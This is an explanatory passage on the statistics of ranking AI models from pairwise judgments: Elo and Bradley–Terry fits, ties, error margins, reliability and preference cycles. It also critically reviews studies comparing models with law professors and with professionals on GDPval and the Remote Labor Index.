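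The Elo update counts a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and K sets how far one game can move a rating. With K at 32, a player with a 68% chance of winning gains about 10 points for a win and loses about 22 for a defeat. Updating after each game avoids refitting the whole history, but it makes the ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose A and B start level and A wins seven games out of ten. If A wins the first seven and loses the last three, A finishes 43 points ahead. If the losses come first, A finishes 127 points ahead. Maximum likelihood gives A a lead of 147 points in both cases.

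Chess ratings reasonably give recent games more weight, because players improve and decline. A stored answer does not change, so it seems better to fit all the verdicts together. Many rankings called Elo do this and borrow only the 400-point scale.

The basic Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for ties, so researchers usually count each one as half a win for both sides. A record of 40 wins, 25 ties and 35 losses then gets the same score as 5 wins and 95 ties, which is 52.5%, or a lead of about 17 Elo points. In the first case judges usually have a preference but disagree about it, while in the second they can hardly tell the answers apart.

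Two older extensions of the model assign ties a probability. In Rao and Kupper's version, the judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference is below a threshold. If equally good answers tie a quarter of the time, two competitors as far apart as A and C will tie about 15% of the time. Davidson's version uses a different formula but also makes ties more common between close competitors. When Ameli and colleagues applied both to votes from Chatbot Arena, the errors in predicting ties exceeded 10%. Letting the tendency to tie vary from pair to pair made the errors about a hundred times smaller. Closeness in quality therefore can't be the only reason for ties. Some pairs of chatbots may also tie because they give very similar answers.

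### How far off a win rate can be

If the verdicts are independent, a win rate of 60% from 200 comparisons has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the result is 60% plus or minus 7 points. In Elo terms, the lead could be anything from about 22 to 121 points. Halving the margin would take 800 verdicts.

The example with A, B and C rests on only 30 verdicts. The 131-point gap between A and B has a margin of error of about 195 points, so B could easily be better. The gap between A and C is 263 points with a margin of about 212, which is just enough to say that A is probably better. About 29% of the information on how A compares with B comes indirectly, from their results against C. Using this indirect evidence is the main statistical advantage of fitting all the verdicts together, but it helps only if the model is right.

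These margins use a normal approximation, which is poor for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. For seven wins out of ten, an exact calculation gives a range of roughly 35% to 93%.

Independence is usually the bigger problem. Suppose the 200 verdicts come from 50 prompts with four judges each. If A happened to write an excellent answer to the question about pigs, all four judges will probably prefer it, and the last three verdicts add little information. A standard formula, which *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses for human votes, multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of verdicts in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If ρ is 0.5, the variance is 2.5 times as large, so the 200 verdicts are worth 80 independent ones and the margin grows from 7 points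 to 11. If the four judges always agree, there are in effect only 50 verdicts and the margin is 14 points.

The same thing happens when verdicts come from the same judge. Ten judges who each give 20 verdicts may differ in how much they like A's style. Even a correlation of 0.1 within each judge's verdicts raises the margin to about 12 points, and the increase is larger when each judge gives more of the verdicts.

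Researchers can correct for this with clustered standard errors. According to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), the size of the correction depends on how closely related the scores in a group are. If they are unrelated, the correction does nothing, and if they are identical, each group counts as a single observation. On Chatbot Arena, correcting for shared prompts makes almost no difference, because visitors rarely type the same one. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found that it changed the standard errors by less than 0.1% for 99% of the pairs of models. Models on Chatbot Arena are hard to rank because they are so close in quality. The correction can matter much more in a study with 50 prompts and a small panel, where many judgments share a prompt or a judge.

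*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) shows how much a small panel can matter. Three people rated the output of eight systems on 290 items. The differences between the systems were highly significant when the analysis treated these three people as the only raters of interest. They were no longer significant (p = 0.76) when it treated them as a sample from a larger population, because the raters favoured different systems. The raters also differed greatly in strictness. Comparing outputs in pairs would have removed the effect of strictness, but not the disagreement over which systems were better.

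Adding automated judges to a panel helps less than adding independent ones would, because automated judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and concluded that the panel was worth about two independent votes. *RoPoLL* (2026) found average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 automated judges. If judges have an average correlation of γ, even an infinitely large panel is worth only 1/γ independent judges, or between 1.4 and 2 for these correlations. These figures may be too low, since good judges should agree to some extent because they recognise the same quality. Even so, it would be a mistake to count nine models' verdicts on one pair as nine independent pieces of evidence.

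### Reliability coefficients

A margin of error describes one score or one gap. The two reliability statistics introduced earlier describe a whole scale. Scale separation reliability compares the spread of the scores with their typical error:

SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD is the standard deviation of the fitted scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a trial in which 28 judges compared about 350 pupils' design portfolios. The scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical error of 0.67, which gives a reliability of (9 − 0.45) / 9, or 0.95.

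Reliability depends heavily on how much the competitors differ in quality. If the portfolios had been closer in quality, with a standard deviation of 1 and the same error, the reliability would have been 0.55. Conversely, adding a few very weak models to an AI leaderboard raises its reliability without making the order of the best models, which is usually what people want to know, any more certain.

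Split-half reliability is easier to interpret, since it is the correlation between scales from two random halves of the judges. Researchers repeat the split many times and take the average or median. The result underestimates the full panel's reliability because each half has only half of the data. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), corrects for this. Across their 101 datasets, Kinnear and colleagues found a median split-half reliability of .79 and a median SSR of .91. Applying the formula to .79 gives .88, which removes most of the gap between the two statistics.

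Some of it can remain, though. In one unpublished study with nine novice judges, the SSR was a respectable .76, but the split-half correlation was only .26. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) lists judges who apply different standards as one reason SSR can be too high.

In a 2019 meta-analysis of 49 assessments, Verhavert and colleagues found that each piece of work should appear in 10 to 14 comparisons for a scale reliability of .70, and in 26 to 37 for .90. These numbers are easy to misread because every comparison involves two pieces of work. Kinnear and colleagues, who set out to check the meta-analysis, recommend ten comparisons per item, meaning ten times as many comparisons as items, so each item appears 20 times. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* recommends 41 appearances per item, based on simulations in which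 the true scores are known.

| Advice | Appearances per essay | Total comparisons for 100 essays |
|---|---|---|
| Verhavert and colleagues, for .70 | 10–14 | 500–700 |
| Kinnear and colleagues, for an SSR of .8 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Verhavert and colleagues, for .90 | 26–37 | 1,300–1,850 |
| *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* | 41 | 2,050 |

All of this advice comes from research on large sets of widely varying items, mostly pupils' work. It is of little use to someone comparing two leading AI models, which may be so close that telling them apart takes hundreds of comparisons.

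### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

To save work, the software in Kimbell's trial showed judges pairs of portfolios with similar scores rather than random pairs. This adaptive selection turned out to make the reliability figures untrustworthy.

*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing could produce an SSR above 0.8 from random data. If judges tossed a coin for every pair of essays, a few essays would win all of their first four rounds by luck. Adaptive pairing would have matched them with other winning essays rather than with random opponents, so the statistical model would treat their wins as evidence that they were exceptionally good. It would place lucky essays too high and unlucky ones too low, and the SSR formula would count the extra spread as real differences in quality.

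Real data fit this explanation. Among assessments with similar numbers of comparisons, Kinnear and colleagues found an average SSR of 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without it. The most worrying case comes from the International Baccalaureate's Theory of Knowledge course, whose essays are about as close to conceptual questions as school exams get. Kimbell reports that two panels judged the same essays with an adaptive system. The SSR was 0.95, but the two panels' rankings correlated at only 0.64. Adaptive pairing is a plausible cause of this gap, although the panels may also have disagreed about what makes a good essay. In two mathematics studies that used the same software, the corresponding correlations were 0.86 and 0.87.

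The software's developers responded by making it less adaptive. It had originally aimed for pairs in which the favourite had about a 66% chance of winning. They recommended raising this to about 82% or more, and completing at least 15 rounds of judging before trusting the reliability figure. Bramley accepted this, but asked whether adaptive pairing was still worthwhile. The question seems fair, since a comparison with an 82% favourite gives only 60% as much information as an even one.

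Hamilton and Tawn prefer correcting the estimates to giving up the efficiency of adaptive pairing. They simulated 100 items over 20 rounds and found that the most common adjustment for extreme scores left a substantial bias under adaptive pairing. Another adjustment, which treats every item as having won and lost a small fraction of a comparison against every other item, worked much better. They could remove most of the remaining bias by simulating new data from the fitted scores and measuring how far the new estimates drifted from those scores. Until such corrections are standard, the safest check on an adaptive study is to have a second panel judge the same items.

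### When one scale is not enough

Everything so far assumes that each competitor has a single strength and that all judges see roughly the same one. This assumption has two testable consequences. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Also, A's log odds against B plus B's log odds against C must equal A's log odds against C. In the example, these are 0.85, 0.85 and 1.39, so the sum is too large by 0.31. But with ten comparisons per pair, the standard error of this discrepancy is about 1.3, so the data can't show whether the assumption holds, and the same is true of most small studies.

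We have good reason to expect the assumption to fail sometimes. Suppose three judges read three replies to the question about pigs. Reply A is rigorous, B is clear and C is humane, and each judge ranks these virtues differently.

| Judge | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | A | B | C |
| Judge 2 | B | C | A |
| Judge 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each judge is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three replies the same strength and so predicts an even split for every pair, when the actual split is two to one. Adding more judges with the same three rankings would only make the cycle more certain.

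Opposite tastes cause a different problem. Suppose 50 judges accept animal experiments and 50 object to them. Reply P defends the experiments, Q condemns them and R sets out both sides. The first group ranks them P, R, Q and the second Q, R, P. Every pair splits 50–50, so the fitted strengths are all equal. A panel that couldn't tell the replies apart would produce the same scores, yet every judge here has a firm preference. With the same replies but a panel of 70 defenders and 30 objectors, P would beat Q 70% of the time, and the fitted scores would put P about 200 Elo points ahead of Q.

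*Judging with Confidence* (2025) avoids this problem by defining the true preference for a pair as the average over the whole population of judges. If each judge has a fixed opinion, this average is the share who prefer one answer. A random sample of judges estimates that share without bias, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise. The average is a sensible target for a company that wants to please as many users as possible, but a poor one for anyone who wants to know which argument is better, because an accurate 50% could mean that judges are indifferent or that they strongly disagree.

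The usual reliability statistics may not reveal the camps either. A random split puts some of each camp in both halves, so the scales from the two halves can still agree on everything else, such as which replies are badly written. Two simple checks work better. Researchers can ask the same judge about the same pair again some weeks later. The disagreement with other judges is probably real if the judge repeats the verdict, and probably noise if the judge changes sides. Researchers can also fit a separate scale for each group of judges who might differ.

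Food tests suggest that the problem is real where taste is involved. In Kinnear and colleagues' collection, studies of coffee, ice cream and pizza had an SSR below .8 even though each product appeared in more than 100 comparisons. People like different things, and judging fiction may well be more like judging food than like judging a mathematics exam.

### Cycles in automated judges

A single automated judge can also have circular preferences, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested this with two older judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each compared three models' answers to the same prompt, in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when all three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent on 21% to 23%. Tossing a coin for each of the three pairs would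 produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did hardly better than chance. The order of the answers affected at least one of its three verdicts on over 96% of prompts.

Most of these cycles cancelled out in the totals. When GPT-4-Turbo compared 20 models in both orders, no three models formed a cycle overall. But the win rates still didn't fit on one scale. GPT-4-Turbo, also a competitor, drew level with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should then have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time too, but it won 72%. Small discrepancies like this were enough to reorder close models. When each of the 20 models served in turn as the fixed opponent, only 20% of models kept the same rank throughout.

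Fixing the judge is difficult. A checklist of criteria reduced the inconsistency slightly. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to order but produced more cycles, and allowing ties made both problems worse. *ELSPR* (2025) describes the gains from changing the prompt as limited, and instead removes inconsistent preferences from the data that developers use to train judges. A simpler remedy is a full tournament with a Bradley–Terry fit, which raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. Comparing each new model only with opponents near its estimated level did almost as well and takes fewer comparisons. For a leaderboard of 20 models, it needs five opponents.

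The gap between the two older judges suggests that current judges, which are much stronger, produce fewer cycles. But current judges often compare closely matched models, where GPT-4-Turbo did worst.

### Copies, and other ways to count

Near-identical prompts distort a ranking. If A and B each win 50 of 100 prompts, and someone adds 20 close copies of a prompt that A won, A's win rate rises to 58%. The margin of error also shrinks, because the calculation counts the copies as new evidence. Removing duplicates, or counting each group of similar prompts once, solves most of the problem.

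Copies of a competitor are harder to deal with, and they are one reason public rankings can be fragile. If one scale describes the results, copying a competitor shouldn't systematically change the estimated strength of the others. But it can when the results form a cycle. Suppose again that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, so that all three have equal scores. C's developer then enters a second, nearly identical model, and every pair meets equally often. B now has another opponent that it usually beats, and A has another that it usually loses to. B's average win rate rises to 56% and A's falls to 44%. In a Bradley–Terry fit, B ends up about 58 Elo points above A, although A still beats B two times out of three.

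Adding copies of a competitor can change a ranking, but voting theory offers rules that resist this. When every pair meets equally often, a Bradley–Terry ranking orders competitors by total wins, much like the Borda count, in which voters give points for each place in their ranking. The Borda count is sensitive to copies. Another approach looks for a Condorcet winner, a competitor that beats every other one head to head. If there isn't one, the ranked-pairs method accepts the most decisive results first and skips any that would complete a cycle. Copies generally don't affect its winner. But the method needs a result for every pair, and a few noisy verdicts can decide which results it skips.

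Another approach comes from game theory. Two players each pick a competitor, knowing all the win rates, and the player whose pick wins the comparison scores a point. In the cycle, the best strategy is to pick A, B and C a third of the time each, and these probabilities become the scores. If a copy of C is added, C and the copy share C's third, and A and B keep theirs. But the method discards most of the ranking. In the first example, where A beats both B and C, the best strategy is always to pick A, so B and C both get zero, although B is clearly better than C on the same evidence. A would get the whole score even if it beat each of the others only 51 to 49. The method is therefore more useful for detecting cycles than for reporting results.

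*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* cites research on competitive games which found that cycles are most common among middling players and rarer among the very good and the very bad. This may not be true of essays, since the best answers to a moral question may differ more in what they value than mediocre ones do.

No counting rule can solve the problem in the example of the two camps. With 50 judges on each side, every method described here gives a draw, and with 70 for P and 30 against, every method ranks P first. To learn more, researchers have to record which judge gave which verdict and publish separate results where the groups differ.

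## Experts comparing professional answers: law teaching and paid work

Experts are the obvious judges of professional work, but they may disagree with each other for the same reasons as anyone else. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models answer law students' questions and whether the professors judging the answers shared a standard.

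The researchers invited all 60 professors who had recently taught contract law from one casebook, and 16 took part. Each professor submitted eight questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. Ten are about a case or statute, ten about a legal doctrine, ten about how the law applies to an invented story, and ten about the policy behind a rule. In one story, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then revokes the offer through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway there. One policy question is why a person who makes an offer can't stipulate that silence will count as acceptance.

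Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had written. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions. NotebookLM could draw on the text of the casebook. Finally, the professors saw pairs of unlabelled answers side by side, in random order, and chose the one they would rather give to a student. They couldn't declare a tie, and nobody judged their own answers. They made 2,918 comparisons in total.

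Gemini won 75.9% of its comparisons with professors, and NotebookLM won 74.8%. All sixteen judges preferred the models overall, and the judge who favored them least chose them 56% of the time. The professors' answers varied widely in quality, with the weakest professor beating the models in 3% of comparisons and the strongest in 51%. The models were therefore about as good as the best professor and much better than most. In a Bradley–Terry ranking, the best professor came between the two models.

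Judges could also flag an answer as likely to harm a student's learning. They flagged 3.53% of the models' answers and 12.06% of the professors', although the rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to nearly 40%. A flag might mean that an answer was false, or only that it was too curt to be useful. The comparison is probably a little unfair to the professors, because a mediocre answer looks worse beside a good one, and their answers always appeared next to a model's, while the models' answers sometimes appeared next to another model's.

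The results also show why comparing models against a human baseline is a poor way to rank them. Gemini and NotebookLM did almost equally well against the professors. From those win rates, a Bradley–Terry model would predict that Gemini wins about 52% of direct comparisons with NotebookLM, but the judges preferred Gemini in about 60% of them.

Salinas and colleagues chose law because good answers often depend on judgement, but the professors labelled 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear answer. They labelled only ten as unclear, either because the legal standard is vague or because no rule settles the matter. The models' advantage didn't differ significantly between these groups, though ten questions are too few to detect a modest difference.

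### Did the professors share a standard?

If judges prefer a model's answers three times in four, they will often agree even if they have nothing else in common. Salinas and colleagues tried to separate this from a shared idea of quality. For each pair of answers, they took p, the share of judges who preferred Gemini's answer, and calculated

minimum agreement = |1 − 2p|

They compared this with the observed agreement, the share of all pairs of judges that gave the same verdict. It was about 77% on policy questions, 68% on cases and statutes, and 65% in the other two categories. These figures were well above the minimum, and the researchers concluded that the professors shared a professional standard.

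The conclusion may be right, but this test can't support it, because observed agreement can never be lower than the minimum. Suppose four judges split evenly. Two of the six possible pairings agree, so observed agreement is 33%, while the minimum is |1 − 2 × 0.5|, or 0. We would expect an even split from judges with no common standard, yet it would pass this test for a common standard. Observed agreement exceeds the minimum whenever at least two judges take the less popular side.

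A better baseline for the professors' agreement is a set of independent judges who each prefer Gemini 76% of the time. Such judges would agree on about 63% of pairs. Against that baseline, 65% agreement is barely above chance, while 77% gives a kappa of about 0.37. So the professors agreed most on policy questions, which are the least settled of the four kinds. This fits the idea that people can agree about the quality of an argument without agreeing about its conclusion, but it may also just mean that some of the policy answers were plainly poor.

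Other results in the paper are stronger evidence of a shared standard. Without one, every professor would have lost to the models about equally often, apart from luck, and a range from 3% to 51% is far too wide for luck to explain. Judges were also more likely to choose a professor's answer over a model's when the other judges thought highly of that professor. The judges clearly shared some sense of which colleagues wrote weak answers, but it is less clear that they agreed on the close calls.

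### Style, haste and the choice of judges

The judges may have preferred the models' style rather than their content. To limit this, Salinas and colleagues told the models to write 50 to 108 words, a range that covers the middle half of the professors' own sample answers. Even so, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had nearly twice the odds of winning. The researchers also measured six other features, including reading ease, structure and confident wording, and used all seven to predict which answers the judges would prefer. The models won more often than predicted, especially where the features favoured them least.

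This is decent evidence against a simple explanation such as "longer answers win", but it doesn't establish that the legal content of the models' answers was better, because a reading-ease formula and a count of question marks don't capture much of what makes prose look polished.

A more common objection is that the professors hardly tried. They were instructed to spend no more than three minutes on an answer and to avoid research, as if a line of students were waiting. Writing 90 words in three minutes leaves little time to think. This is a reasonable imitation of office hours, except that in person a professor could ask what the student had misunderstood. The result is therefore relevant to a student deciding whether to ask a chatbot a quick question, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the models know more contract law than the professors do. Unfamiliar topics don't explain the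 gap. The professors marked only 14 of their 153 answers as outside their course or as needing research, and excluding these barely changed the results.

The judges were also fast, taking around 45 seconds per verdict. That is long enough to see whether an answer is clear and addresses the question, but a judge who doesn't teach a particular case could easily miss a confident misstatement of it. Such misses may be a bigger problem than the three-minute limit, because they favor fluent answers with a wrong detail, which language models are good at producing.

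The judges had also written the human answers. They might have favoured colleagues' answers or ones that resembled their own, but either tendency would have helped the humans. The weaker writers might also have been easily impressed. Salinas and colleagues checked whether professors who wrote better answers were also better at recognising good human answers, and found no strong relationship. With only 16 judges, however, a correlation would need to be above about 0.5 to be statistically significant.

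The judges also appear to be co-authors of the paper. Besides the Stanford team, its author list has sixteen people from fourteen institutions, which matches the description of the panel, and three of the sixteen wrote the casebook. Co-authors have an interest in a striking result, but the judging was blind, so they could have acted on that interest only if they recognised the models' style. The researchers had warned them that an opening like "This is a great question!" did not reveal an answer's source, because many professors had written similar openings. Asking the judges to guess each answer's source would have shown how well the blinding worked.

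The effect of self-selection is less clear. Professors who volunteer for a study of AI may like AI's answers more than their colleagues do. But 38% of the volunteers taught at the fourteen top-ranked law schools, compared with 22% of everyone invited, so the human baseline may have been stronger than average.

### An automated judge for the newer models

The professors had time to judge only two models, both from 2025. To rank newer ones, Salinas and colleagues used Llama-4 Maverick, a model from Meta, as an automated judge. They first tested it on 754 pairs that the professors had judged. For each professor, they took the majority vote of the others and checked how often the professor and Maverick each matched it. Maverick matched the majority about as often as the professor who agreed most with the rest, and more often than most of the others.

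This test is easier than it looks because the models usually beat the professors. A judge that always chose the model would match the majority on most of those pairs. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that Maverick could tell two strong models apart, which was now its main task.

Maverick then made 42,652 comparisons. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, followed by ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and put every model above the professors. Oddly, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Google may have stopped tuning its models for teaching, but Maverick may also be unreliable on close comparisons. The published margins of error don't show which explanation is right, because they were calculated as if the verdicts were independent, when all of them come from one judge and concern the same 40 questions. Maverick could not, however, have favoured closely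 related models, because no Meta models were included.

### GDPval: a day's work in place of three minutes

The human work in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, took around seven hours per task, so it wasn't rushed as the professors' answers were. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they picked the occupations with the highest total earnings that involve mostly computer work, for a total of 44, from lawyers to nurses. Practitioners then turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each consists of a request, often with files attached, and the finished product, which serves as the human baseline. Reviewers checked each task five times on average.

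The main results come from 220 of these tasks, five per occupation. Each grader worked in the same occupation as the task's author. Graders saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled products, then ranked the products and explained their ranking. This process took 109 minutes on average the first time a grader saw a task.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. The 1,980 verdicts on it cover 220 tasks, so the margin of error is between 2 and 7 percentage points, depending on how strongly verdicts on the same task correlate. Graders liked Claude's layout and visual design, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy and following instructions. Presentation affected the scores. GPT-5's win rate rose by about 5 points when Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its work, mainly for formatting errors.

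To measure agreement, they gave each verdict a number H, which is 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Then

agreement = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two graders score 1 if they give the same verdict, 0.5 if one picks a winner and the other calls a tie, and 0 if they pick opposite winners. On this measure, agreement was 71% between experts and 66% between experts and an automated grader built on GPT-5.

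The five-point gap is more significant than it looks because the half marks raise the level of agreement expected by chance. Two graders who chose among win, tie and loss at random, with equal probability, would score 56%. The experts are 15 points above that level and the automated grader is 10 points above it, so the automated grader's agreement beyond chance is about a third lower than the experts'.

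Experts agreed most about the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that weak work is easier to tell apart from an expert's, but chance also plays a part. GPT-4o's win rate was only 12.5%, and two independent graders who each preferred its work that often, with no ties, would agree 78% of the time. The overall agreement rate of 71% therefore probably overstates how well experts agree about strong models.

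The automated grader, itself an OpenAI model, was less reliable on work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses. The grader also couldn't grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some of them because it had no internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend using human experts to grade the work.

The models' recognisable styles weakened the blinding of the human graders. We don't know whether this raised or lowered the models' scores, since some graders may distrust AI work and others may be impressed by it. OpenAI ran the test and a competitor's model came first, which is mildly reassuring.

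Other experts later reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost. In nearly half of their ratings, they called its work acceptable but worse than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including 3% that were catastrophic, a label for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In the remaining 23%, the second expert thought the model had done better than the human. It would be wrong to add that 23% to GPT-5's wins, because a second review of its wins would presumably overturn some of those too.

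Later models have done much better. In OpenAI's updated results, several models won or tied more than half of their comparisons with industry experts, and the best won or tied about 74%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, notes that the public leaderboard gives both a win rate and a rate for wins plus ties, so a headline figure could be either one.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* uses an automated judge and reports Elo ratings. In late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, just ahead of Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856). The scale is anchored to another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600, so Claude Opus 5.5 should beat that model about 82% of the time. The ratings don't measure how either model would do against an expert.

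### Freelance projects and the client's standard

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a harder test from complete freelance projects. They paid freelancers for samples of past work, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished product, and added some projects from elsewhere. The 240 projects include animation, architecture, product design and video games. Half of them took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 29 hours.

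Evaluators know which work is the professional's and use it as a reference. They decide whether the AI's version meets the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. Three evaluators assess each project, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the majority says yes. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could satisfy the listed items and still fall short of professional standards.

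Evaluators who know they are looking at AI work may judge it more harshly. This probably made little difference at first, when about 36% of the AI products were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files, but it could matter more now that the work is better.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent, Manus, completed 6 of 240 projects, or 2.5%. The next two agents completed 5 each, so Manus led by a single project. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, and Scale Labs, which runs the human evaluations, gives the same number as its evidence of reliability. But because nearly every project fails, evaluators could agree that often by chance. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time.

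The separate comparisons between two AI products are more informative. Evaluators could prefer either product or call them equal, and they agreed 57% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. They gave opposite preferences only 6% of the time. These are good results for such complicated work, and they suggest that evaluators can recognise partial progress even when no client would accept either product.

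Scores have risen quickly since then. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators scored Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic announced a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 of 240 projects, and listed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21% each.

Some of the increase from 2025 to July came from a better setup for the agents rather than from the models. By July, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each product until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Allowing revision seems fair, since freelancers revise their work too.

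The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale Labs, also tried to replace the evaluators with an automated judge. The center adjusted the judge to pass about 3% of older models' work, as the human evaluators had. The judge then overrated newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's when people passed 8.3%. It still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Such a judge could be good enough for choosing between two models but too inaccurate for estimating how much work either can do.

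One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The brief asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and had no textures. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI systems are still unreliable at using the software needed to do so.

Human evaluators can judge the work, but in the original study they spent an average of only 11 minutes per project. They can reject a corrupted file at a glance, but accepting a good product takes longer because they have to rule out hidden faults, and they now have many more plausible products to check. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. At a pass rate of 41%, evaluators would agree by chance only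 about 52% of the time, so a new agreement figure would be more informative than the earlier one.

### What it means to beat an expert

| | Contract law answers | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's time per piece of work | 3 minutes at most | About 7 hours | 29 hours on average |
| Judge's time per verdict | 45 seconds | 109 minutes for a first grading | 11 minutes |
| Did judges know which was AI? | Only from style | Only from style | Yes |
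| Ties | Not allowed | Allowed | Count as success |
| Best model in the original study | 76% wins | 47.6% wins or ties | 2.5% wins or ties |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index came out about a month apart in 2025, and both compared leading models with experienced professionals. GDPval put the best model close to parity, and the Remote Labor Index put it near zero. Most of the difference probably comes from the tasks. GDPval's are precisely specified, and many end in a document or spreadsheet, while many Remote Labor Index projects need animation or 3D modelling. A claim that AI "matches experts" therefore means little without a description of the tasks.

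The time a task takes people doesn't reliably predict how hard it is for models either. In GDPval, models did worse on tasks that took people longer. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the human time increased. Models still fail at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled person, but can finish some coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours.

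The score that would count as equal to a human is also easy to misjudge. Suppose two equally good professionals do the same tasks, and judges call 20% of the comparisons ties. Each professional wins 40% and so wins or ties 60%, which means a model that wins or ties 50% against them is still slightly behind. On the Remote Labor Index, 100% is too high a standard, because a second freelancer wouldn't equal the first on every project. The best way to find the right standard is to have another professional do some of the same tasks and have judges score that work as if it came from a model.

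The result also depends on which professor the models are compared with. In the contracts study, the models beat the average professor three times out of four and were about level with the best one. Stanford Law School announced the study under the headline *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*. That is fair for quick written answers by most of these professors, but writing such answers is a small part of their job. The judges also chose the answers they would rather give to students, and nobody tested what the students learned. Salinas and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite an experiment in which people remembered slightly less from summaries by language models than from ordinary web searches.

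A win is useful in practice only if someone can recognise it. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a simple case in which an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task personally if it isn't good enough. The task takes the expert 404 minutes without help, and the review takes 109. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the average falls to about 360 minutes. The expert therefore works 1.12 times as fast, although GPT-5 alone is 90 times faster than the expert. By this calculation, trying the model saves time only if its win rate is above roughly 28%. A win rate of 74% would reduce the average to about 220 minutes.

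This calculation assumes that the reviewer can tell good work from bad, and experts who agree only 71% of the time will sometimes get it wrong. It also leaves out the harm from rare catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out. If GPT-5 loses about 60% of the time and 3% of those losses are catastrophic, nearly 2% of all its answers are catastrophic. In a hospital, missing one of those could do harm that far outweighs all the hours saved.

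## Moral advice and fiction: expert and lay readers compared

Moral advice and fiction have looser standards than professional work, and most adults feel able to judge both, so a study's result depends more on who the judges are. Experts and lay readers can reach opposite verdicts on the same fiction. They seem to differ less on moral advice, but the expert panels have been too small to measure the difference well.

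### GPT-4 against The Ethicist

In the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist", readers describe a dilemma and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah advises them. For *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) had GPT-4 answer 20 of these dilemmas. They gave the model one of Appiah's replies to make the styles similar, and used only columns published after the model's release so that Appiah's answers couldn't have been in its training data.

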